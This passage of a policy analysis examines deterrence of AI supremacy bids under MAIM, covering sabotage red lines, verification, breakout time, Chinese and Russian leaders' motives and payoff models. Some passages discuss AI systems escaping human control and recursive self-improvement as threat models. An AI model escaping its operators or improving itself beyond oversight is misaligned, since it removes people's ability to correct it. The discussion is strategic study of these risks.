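MIRI, Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. Wildeford and Delaney ask what level of American AI development would be more than China would tolerate, and find no obvious answer. MIRI adds that AI models improve broadly, so a company trying only to build a better programming assistant may also build a better AI researcher.

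Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is specific enough to forbid, and that threats can work without exact limits anyway. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the US power grid. Similarly, courts enforce rules that require people to act "reasonably". Delaney gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is probably more careful as a result.

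These examples show that a vague rule can restrain people who know roughly what is forbidden. A hacker inside a power company's network knows this, but a research manager who lets AI systems run experiments overnight may have no idea that a foreign government considers this a step toward war. The power grid example is also weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. And a leader willing to take risks may see ambiguity as an opportunity, as Chilton and Weaver warned.

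Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They expect continuing talks between governments to make the lines clearer. If talks fail, they say, the rival will learn from an early act of sabotage that it has crossed one. But by then the rival has already crossed the line, and the attacker is trying to compel it to retreat.

### What rivals can see and how quickly

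A government enforcing a red line can punish a rival that has not crossed it or miss one that has. In an example from AI Frontiers, China buys large numbers of advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. American officials might mistake this project for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. They might also miss a new design that let China pull ahead with ordinary hardware. The article argues that counting chips and data centers is not enough, because better algorithms, designs and training data can matter as much, and that intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once.

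False alarms could be common even if the agencies are good at their work. Suppose they watch 100 projects, one of which is dangerous. If they recognize a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5 percent of the time, they would on average raise about one true alarm and five false ones. A government that ordered sabotage at every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

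The spying methods that reveal how advanced a rival's program is can also be used to steal its work, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage will want to appear less advanced than it is, and may spread false information to do so. AI Frontiers warns that if each side thinks the other would attack on suspicion, both have a reason to attack first. The result could be what Mazarr calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

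Hendrycks and Khoja replied in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits as editor-in-chief. They agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say that this problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that clear escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it. Governments would indeed spy on and fear each other's programs without MAIM. However, an announced policy of sabotage gives a state another reason to hide its program, so MAIM could worsen the problem its later stages are supposed to solve.

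MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect until inspections begin. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with what each country's spies already know and become more precise later. That would solve the problem if the spies can detect enough at the start, which is disputed.

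Faster research makes all this harder. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals have to detect the attempt and respond within that time. If they need two months to recognize it, one to decide and one to act, they can stop a breakout that takes six months. If AI then doubles the pace of research and the breakout takes three months, their response comes a month late.

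MIRI says that a recursion might be over before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if a red line at recursion proved too late. Delaney points out that very slow progress would also be a problem for MAIM, since the leading state might never get far enough ahead to frighten anyone. MAIM works best if AI advances fast enough to alarm a rival but slowly enough for the rival to respond. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 makes slow progress harder to assume, though it does not settle how fast AI will advance.

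### Escalation and the cost of giving in

Wildeford and Delaney's main concern about credibility is that the victim can threaten to retaliate. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that risk before sabotaging an American AI project, and it might decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous. A missile strike on a data center would be riskier still. The United States could try to strengthen this fear by committing to massive retaliation, hardening its projects and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

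An earlier RAND critique by Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller questioned whether either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr's later essay repeats the argument that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the words better describe a bid for total dominance, which a state could reasonably treat as an act of war. They accept that governments do not yet see AI development this way, but expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes. Mutual assured destruction, they point out, would also have sounded absurd in 1930. This may be a good moral argument for sabotage, but it does little to reduce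 the danger in the meantime, because the response to an attack depends on what the victim's leaders think, and they may see a foreign state attacking a legal business.

The RAND critics also argued that giving up an AI project would leave a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged. If that is true, the threat gives the state little reason to give up. Suppose either outcome is worth −50 to its leaders, and racing offers a 20 percent chance of success, worth 100, and an 80 percent chance of sabotage. The expected value of racing is 20 − 40, or −20, which is better than the −50 from giving up. The threat can succeed only if sabotage leaves the state worse off than restraint would.

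Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. That state would have to spend money on defenses, and it might choose less dangerous methods if others reserved their harshest threats for an intelligence recursion. Its behavior would also show others what it intended. These benefits are real, but a government could get all of them without deterring the bid for supremacy, because they come from slowing and steering a program that continues. Hendrycks and Khoja add, however, that they don't believe a state would make such a bid if it expected a response this strong.

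### Alternatives from RAND

Two newer RAND proposals would not try to forbid the development of advanced AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and in some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. He sees a greater danger in a series of separate harms, such as engineered diseases, cyberattacks and systems that escape control. Under his strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would continue to monitor China's progress, keep up with it, and prepare its infrastructure and society to withstand attacks.

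In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first. They want to deter AI-fueled conflict and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without restricting the pace of AI progress. Mueller co-wrote the RAND critique of MAIM in 2025.

Both proposals rely on the older distinction between having a weapon and using it. A state may build what it likes, and threats apply when it attacks someone. This mostly avoids having to see inside a rival's laboratories and decide how much progress is too much. It also leaves other states exposed if AI progress is not gradual. A resilient country might survive a cyberattack and recover from the loss of some data centers, but resilience may not be enough against a rival that has gained a decisive advantage in a few months. A promise not to interfere also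 does not help when a rival is about to lose control of its own system.

### Whether MAIM is tailored to anyone

Hendrycks and colleagues write mostly about "states" and "rivals". They assume that any major power would fear domination, recognize the danger and respond to the prospect of sabotage in roughly the same way. This approach is closer to McNamara's assured destruction than to tailored deterrence. It may be adequate for the forecast, since most governments want to survive. But a government deciding what to forbid, and how to say so, needs to know more about the people it is addressing.

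MIRI makes the same point in its essay, which calls for any use of deterrence in this field to take better account of Chinese perceptions, culture, values and tolerance for risk. It also recommends research on how Chinese and American strategic thinking and technological priorities differ. A cautious leadership might abandon a project that rivals would probably sabotage, while a frightened or ambitious one might continue. But MIRI's own checklist would apply to any country, so it doesn't provide the tailoring that the essay calls for.

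The same work is necessary for the United States. MIRI suggests that a government relying on private firms might hesitate to restrain them for fear of hurting its chance of winning. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American program, because it has less hope of competing. A threat designed for China might therefore be wrong for Russia.

Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to discussing a particular adversary when they answer the objection that governments may lack the foresight to act. They write that many American national security analysts understand the stakes and that "we should assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert". They may well be, but Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Assuming that Chinese analysts see the matter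 as American analysts do is mirror-imaging. A Chinese leadership that expected no such breakthrough would have little reason to threaten an American program over one.

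## What AI supremacy is worth to a rival leader

To deter a bid for AI supremacy, a government must know what the rival leader hopes to gain. The potential gains are large but vague. MIRI describes stakes that range from permanently dominating every opponent to being dominated, or being destroyed by someone else's careless project. Leaders who agree about what AI will be able to do may still want to be first for different reasons, so a threat that restrains one may provoke another.

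### Why a leader might want it

A ruler may want AI supremacy to stay in power. A ruler whose most dangerous enemies are at home could use AI to monitor the population, find dissidents and detect a coup, and might care little about leading the world. AI can also worry such a ruler. China's state security minister has written about the danger deepfakes pose to political security.

Another leader may want supremacy so that nobody else has it. Delaney thinks Chinese leaders would not trust an all-powerful United States to leave them alone, because it has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it saw as challenging its core interests. He also thinks most countries care about their sovereignty above all and will take large risks to protect it. A leader with this motive could accept a world in which no state had supremacy.

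A leader who wants economic growth needs less than AI supremacy. A country can get much of the benefit by putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and offices, and coming second is expensive but not disastrous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count economic competition as a race, because it has no end point and a country that falls behind may catch up.

Prestige comes from being seen to lead, so a leader can gain it from AI models that people use around the world or from writing the rules for AI, but not from a laboratory that remains secret.

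A leader may also want dominance for its own sake. Other governments have little to offer such a leader in exchange for restraint, because dominance is what they are trying to prevent.

Most real leaders would have several of these motives, but they would act on them only if they held certain beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of thinking. The assumptions are that developers can build AGI soon, that sole control of it would bring a decisive advantage, that the nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other state is racing or will race. A leader who wants dominance but doesn't expect AGI for thirty years, for example, has no reason to hurry.

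### Two leaders with the same program

Two countries could have identical AI programs but leaders with different motives. One leader is ambitious and wants to dominate other states. The other is frightened and does not want to dominate anyone, but believes a rival will soon reach supremacy and use it. Both leaders buy every chip they can, build the same data centers, hire equally good researchers, hide their progress and tell their companies to automate AI research as fast as possible.

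If an ambitious leader and a frightened one would build the same AI program, analysts cannot tell from the program which kind of leader they face. A foreign intelligence agency can photograph the data centers, count the chips and perhaps read the companies' email, but it will find the same things in either case. Even an intercepted order to be first no matter what would not help, because both leaders have a reason to give it. Public statements are no more reliable, since the ambitious leader will claim to be acting in self-defense and the frightened one may boast to look strong.

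A threat to sabotage the program lowers the chance of achieving supremacy, so a leader who seeks it out of ambition may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. A leader who seeks it out of fear that an enemy will get there first may react differently. The threat shows that a foreign power wants the program stopped, as an enemy close to supremacy would, so restraint can look more dangerous than before.

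Analysts could learn more from how each leader responds to an offer. Suppose a rival proposes that both sides stop, with inspectors in every large data center. The frightened leader should accept and the ambitious one should refuse. But the frightened leader might also refuse, for fear that the inspectors would identify targets. An ambitious leader who was losing might accept in order to slow the front-runner.

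A rival may also care less about the motive than about the outcome. If the frightened leader's program succeeds, that leader will have as much power as the ambitious one would have had, and may hand it to a successor with other plans. Few governments would want to depend on the restraint of a state with a decisive advantage, though Delaney points out that such a state might leave its rivals alone because a confrontation could reduce its trade and divert resources from its growth.

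### What Chinese leaders say AI is for

In public, Xi Jinping mostly describes AI as a source of growth and national strength. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time since it began in 2018, as Ma reported in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (2026). The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), contains four recommendations, on open innovation, safety, cultural diversity and global governance, none of which concerns superintelligence. Xi called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and said its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

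Xi's interest in prestige is clear from the same speech. He celebrated the founding in Shanghai of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and seminars over five years, and promised an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects this effort to write the rules with China's 2017 goal of becoming the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030.

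Xi sounds more competitive when he addresses the Communist Party. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* gives that translation, but elsewhere translates the same Chinese phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", without the word "decisive". An American analyst looking for a bid for supremacy could treat that word as important evidence. State media published Xi's remarks, so they are not a record of what he says in private.

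China's official plans cover far more than frontier models. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati expected AI to feature throughout the country's 15th Five-Year Plan and connect its policies on industry, energy, data and education. The plan, published in March 2026, included an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", and also covered robots, AI agents and models for particular industries.

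### Whether Beijing is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a state is racing if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before others do. By this definition, a country can build excellent models without racing, and outsiders have to infer its motives to judge whether it is racing.

Many specialists think Beijing is not racing to build AGI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes companies competing to make AI cheaper, to attract more users, and to put it into cars, phones and robots. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. American Affairs warns American readers not to assume that China has settled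 for second best, since the Chinese state may sincerely measure success differently.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, pointed out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* that the AI+ plan contains nothing about AGI or chips. He took this to mean that the government puts more emphasis on getting AI used, not that it fails to see the importance of AGI and chips.

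The best evidence that Xi expects a long contest for AI supremacy is China's response after Washington relaxed its controls on selling it Nvidia's H200 chips. The Chinese government limited imports of the chips to protect its own chip industry. A leader who expected the contest to be over in two years would probably have bought every chip he could. Xi may instead have limited imports because he feared relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again, but that too suggests he was planning for a long competition.

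Jamestown argues the opposite. It traces an AGI policy from the 2017 national AI plan to a state-backed institute for "general artificial intelligence" founded in Beijing in 2020, a 2023 city program for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia. In its view, Beijing pursues both wide use of AI and frontier breakthroughs, because wide use brings revenue and political legitimacy while breakthroughs bring independence from foreign technology. After the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, The Wire China also published an article calling it a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic uses shows a lack of interest in AGI.

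Much of this dispute depends on one Chinese term, which can mean either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI in 2017 but not now, because the 2026 plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. If Qian is right, Jamestown starts its history too early. Jamestown also counts a June 2025 industry ministry meeting about "general large models" as evidence of an AGI strategy, although the 2026 plan distinguishes such models from AGI. The passages Jamestown quotes from the AI+ plan are about agents, scientific models and new kinds of companies, which fits Gong's description.

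The 2026 plan is therefore better evidence than most of what came before it. Still, "explore" is a mild instruction, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. The fairest description seems to be Qian's, that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and will change everything. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined debate between a believer and a skeptic, includes the objection that Beijing has been "all in" on AI for a decade without racing toward AGI, since it spent the early years on things like facial recognition and factory automation.

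### What Chinese scientists expect AGI to be

Even a Chinese leader who wanted AGI might not expect it to come from American methods. Qian finds that many prominent Chinese researchers think human-level AI will have to learn by acting in the physical world, through robots, and that this will take much longer than the months American executives often predict. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session that Xi chaired. He thinks AGI will take more than processing data, because a machine must also sense its surroundings, act on them and adjust to what happens, among people as well as objects.

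If Xi accepts this view, he may fear an American lead in software less than Americans would in his place. But as Qian notes, the view also suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Chinese researchers could become less attached to it if chips became plentiful.

Chinese laboratories are doing some of the work that Americans associate with a race. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", the usual American term for AI that improves itself. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating code is useful whatever one believes about AGI. A foreign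 agency would miss this work if it only searched Chinese documents for declarations about AGI. Looking at the work alone, it might mistake ordinary commercial ambition for a national bid for supremacy.

### Loss of control

Xi said in Shanghai that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Other governments can hold him to that principle. His statement is weak evidence that he fears an AI system might escape its operators, since in the same passage he talks about people abusing AI.

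"Controllable" can also mean several things in Chinese policy. When Xi asked the Politburo for "autonomous and controllable" hardware and software, he meant independence from foreign suppliers. Jamestown expects "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI to mean AI that serves the party's priorities for internal security. Chinese and American officials could agree that AI must stay under control while worrying about different failures.

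Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. Several people who spoke to the society's researchers argued that American chip restrictions can make safety worse. A threat against reckless development would therefore reach leaders who have endorsed caution in principle and engineers who may not think they are being reckless.

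### Who decides in China

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction, the State Council turns it into national plans, and ministries instruct industry. Cities and provinces provide money and computing power and run competitions, while companies build nearly all the leading models. The Jamestown Foundation describes this as a single state-directed effort in which officials mobilize laboratories and firms together.

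Qian also sees ideas moving from scientists and laboratories to the government. State-backed laboratories justify AGI research as a contribution to AI+. The Five-Year Plan's list of promising fields closely resembles what scientists such as Zhou Bowen and Ya-qin Zhang had been saying in 2024 and 2025. Some executives are much more certain about AGI than their government is. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

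A profile of Xi alone would leave out the people most likely to tell him that supremacy is possible. It could also overestimate what he knows, because a company can get close to automated research while telling officials that it is making better software. If a foreign government threatened Xi over that research, he might not yet know about it.

### Russia

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led, though people often quote the first remark as proof of a Russian bid for supremacy.

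Putin approved a national AI strategy in 2019 and a revised one in 2024. Between the two, Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments restricted its access to advanced chips, and many of its programmers left. No Russian company has built a model at the frontier. If Putin still believes, as he said in 2017, that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, he has to expect that someone else will rule it. That would give him a stronger motive to stop the leaders than to try to catch up with them. Delaney's suggestion that Russia may be readier than China to sabotage an American program fits this reading. But a remark to students is weak evidence of what Putin believed even then, and he has had nine years to change his mind.

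### Washington as Beijing might see it

Chinese analysts can find explicit evidence that the United States seeks AI supremacy. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have collected other examples. The administration's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, asked whether the free world could "maintain our preeminence over the authoritarian powers".

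An analyst in Beijing could easily draw the profile of an ambitious leader from these statements. But most of the speakers give fear of China as a reason, and an American reader would probably call the same statements defensive. Delaney mentions that the United States may behave as predicted by "offensive realism," the theory that great powers seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. If the theory is right, fear leads to the same policy as ambition, and Beijing would gain little by working out which one motivates Washington.

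On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement whose subjects include internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That week, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation with Beijing despite progress at a summit with Xi.

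Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington takes the dangers seriously enough to want auditors but not enough to slow down. The accord's name could also mislead them. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A Chinese reader who did not know this might think the US government had announced a superintelligence project, much as an American might misread a Chinese document about general-purpose models as being about AGI.

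Beijing also has to decide whose intentions to study, since the American public may not share the president's wish to win. Delaney doubts that a decisive advantage matters much to ordinary Americans and thinks they would care far more about avoiding a nuclear war. MIRI thinks neither government is likely to accept inferiority. The American case for racing depends partly on the belief that China is racing too. If China is not racing, the United States is giving it a reason to start.

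### How quickly a profile goes out of date

Ford warned that leaders and circumstances change faster than weapons do. The value a leader places on AI supremacy can change within a year, because it depends on what the technology seems able to do.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR track this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 they reported that time horizons on their tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Publicly available models already had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continues, they will reach about 270 hours by late 2027, nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A leader who now thinks of AI as a good programming assistant might by then think of it as a workforce,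 but would still be far from believing that it can defeat another country's armed forces.

Leaders may also read the same data differently. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time is 33 times what OpenAI's models manage in the company's own work, and 41 times Google's figure. If AI's performance on real work improved at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that it has improved more slowly, so the delay would be longer. A government that trusts Naam's figures would think it has more time than one that trusts METR's trend, and each could misjudge how urgent the matter looks to the other.

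Expectations can change faster than the technology. Four days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had led many people to expect a breakthrough sooner. These were mostly people who already followed the subject closely, and there is no sign yet that it changed the views of Politburo members.

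Judgments about China have also become outdated quickly. In December 2025 the American policy analyst Dean Ball was relieved that Beijing did not seem "AGI-pilled", and worried about what it might do if that changed. Three months later AGI was in China's Five-Year Plan. Anyone relying on Ball's description then had to check it again, though the plan did not prove him wrong. Analysts could make such checks easier by dating each judgment and writing down what would overturn it. An order from Beijing to buy every available Nvidia chip would be a stronger sign that its beliefs had changed than another mention of AGI in a plan, though Xi could give that order out of either ambition or fear.

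## Can any threat outweigh the prize of AI supremacy?

Studying a rival leader's motives is useful only if some threat or promise could change what that leader does. A pessimist would say that none can when the prize is AI supremacy, for these reasons:

1. Supremacy is worth more than any punishment a state could survive.
2. A state that wins supremacy leaves its rivals unable to punish it.
3. A state that holds back lets a rival win.

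If all this is true, no threat would be large enough to deter a leader from seeking AI supremacy, because a leader who succeeded would never suffer the threatened harm and holding back would mean losing everything anyway.

MIRI doubts that the prospect of a delay would deter a highly motivated state from seeking world dominance, which supports the claim about the size of the prize. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) supports the claim that holding back means losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument, with a mathematical model of a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and the loser cannot retaliate.

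### Whether the prize exceeds every cost

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They think officials might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War considered defeat worse than nuclear war. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk during the Manhattan Project that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

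The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence of what leaders do than a slogan is, and it offers some support for both answers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it to show that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. But the crisis ended when Khrushchev gave up the missiles, after Kennedy had both threatened him and promised not to invade Cuba.

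A large prize also matters less if the leader is unlikely to win it. A 5 percent chance of a prize worth 100 has an expected value of 5, which a modest threat can outweigh. A leader who placed infinite value on supremacy would race despite any threat, even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. China's decision to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 chips does not look like the choice of such a leader.

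Nuclear war would clearly outweigh the benefits of AI supremacy, but the pessimist excludes it by counting only punishments a state could survive. It is also hard to threaten believably. US Strategic Command warns that adversaries may disbelieve an American threat if they care far more about the outcome than the United States does. With AI, the state making the threat may think its own survival is at stake too, which makes the threat easier to believe.

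This depends on its leaders taking superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence. They find it hard to imagine either power going to war over research that looks harmless, but consider war more likely if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly.

### Whether a winner escapes punishment

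Tan points out that a leader in a nuclear standoff survives by waiting and must expect retaliation for striking first. More destructive weapons strengthen the reason to wait. In Tan's AI race, the winner dominates the loser in every field and so has no retaliation to fear.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that even a state with AGI would find it extremely hard to protect all its cities from nuclear attack. A rival without AGI could still fire missiles, smuggle bombs across the border or hide them in cities beforehand. The rival would therefore be dangerous to invade and could resist coercion over its most vital interests.

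Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Disarming a nuclear power has always cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to automate much of the engineering and administrative work that makes military hardware expensive. If the leading state could build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million each, the advantage would reverse. The leading state might then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, radar satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, and underwater drones to follow the submarines.

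Pimpale expects the savings by the mid-2030s, but the leading state would still have to build and launch all this equipment. Until it finished, its rivals could punish it, and they would probably see much of the construction. Pimpale's list of requirements for a disarming strike also leaves out smuggled bombs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further than Pimpale, predicting that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research group, treats this as possible but uncertain. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that whether nuclear deterrence survives would affect both the risks and the stakes of competition in AI.

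A state could therefore lead in AI for years before it was safe from punishment, if it ever was, and until then a threat to punish it would still have force. But Pimpale warns that a lagging state must act before the gap becomes overwhelming, so its threat would weaken the longer it waited.

### Whether holding back hands victory to a rival

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. Suppose both states have a capability of 10 and the weight is 1, so each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other advances to 12, the paused state's security falls to −2. Safety work slows progress, so each state does as little of it as possible.

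This result depends on the formula having no term for the harm an uncontrolled system would do. The paper leaves it out because it assumes that states value relative capability over safety, on the grounds that defeat is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a prospective one. A government that cared about both risks would not always lose by pausing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because being first might not bring a decisive advantage, and the payoff when both states race falls from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. If its rival holds back, a state then gets 3 whether it races or not. Racing is better only if the rival also races, in which case it brings 1 instead of 0. They argue that a rival is not certain to race, and that a state that starts racing may lead its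 rival to do the same.

American leaders seem to have little reason to believe that restraint means defeat. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese leaders have more reason to believe that restraint means defeat, because President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States will stay ahead.

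### The same threat against two leaders

The earlier formula, in which a leader acts when *pB − qC > R*, shows how much this belief matters. B is now the value of supremacy and p is the chance of winning it, C is the harm from punishment and q is the chance of being punished, and R is the value of holding back. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a leader values supremacy at 100 and sees a 0.4 chance of achieving it. A foreign government threatens a punishment whose harm the leader puts at 90, with a 0.5 chance of suffering it. The expected value of acting is 40 − 45, or −5. A secure leader, who thinks holding back would change nothing, sets its value, R, at 0 and holds back. A frightened leader, who expects a rival to exploit restraint, sets R at −30 and acts, because −5 is better than −30.

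To deter the frightened leader by punishment alone, the foreign government would have to raise the penalty above 140. It could instead cut the leader's chance of success to 0.1, which would make acting worth 10 − 45, or −35. Or it could raise R to 0 by convincing the leader that restraint was safe, and then the original threat would be enough.

Cutting the chance of success that far would be hard, since MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project, not stop it. A threat of sabotage might also frighten the leader further. If R fell from −30 to −40, acting, at −35, would again be the better choice.

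If the pessimist is right that a successful leader escapes punishment, the leader has a 0.6 chance of failing and then a 0.5 chance of losing 90, so acting is worth 40 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 90, or 13. Even the secure leader now acts. Punishment alone would have to impose a loss of more than 133 to deter the secure leader and more than 233 to deter the frightened one.

Reducing the chance of success still works, because a leader who fails can expect punishment. If the chance of success is 0.1, acting is worth 10 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 90, or −30.5, which is just low enough to deter the frightened leader.

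A risk-acceptant leader would also be harder to deter. If the leader expects punishment whether or not the project succeeds, but counts it at half its full weight, acting is worth 40 − 22.5, or 17.5, so this leader acts even when R is 0. Cutting the chance of success to 0.1 would lower the value of acting to −12.5, which would deter a secure leader but not a frightened one.

The pessimist is right about some leaders. As in the example of Japan, a threat cannot deter a leader who thinks restraint is worse than certain failure and punishment (here, an R below −90). But that is because restraint looks so bad to the leader, and it would be true even if the prize were small.

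### When fear of losing control helps

So far, the leader has assumed that a successful project would stay under control. Suppose loss of control would make success worth −100 instead of 100. If the leader puts the chance of this at 30 percent, success is worth 70 − 30, or 40. Acting is worth 0.4 × 40 − 45, or −29, so the frightened leader still acts, but only barely. At 35 percent, success is worth 30 and acting is worth −33, so the leader holds back.

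This fear also makes foreign threats more effective. When the frightened leader sees a 30 percent risk of losing control, the punishment needed to deter them falls from just over 140 to just over 92.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses avoids this risk but loses speed.

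In the winner-takes-all version of the model, when the states are fairly sure of the technology, there are two thresholds for evenly matched rivals. Each state would pause if the other did, provided it thought a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. For it to pause while the other raced, that ratio would have to be nearly nine. Between these thresholds, both could pause or both could race, depending on whether they trusted each other. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

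Tan reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on when states deploy AGI. A catastrophe would harm everyone, so a state that waits faces the same danger from its rival's system as it would have faced from its own. The expected harm therefore cancels out when the state compares deploying with waiting.

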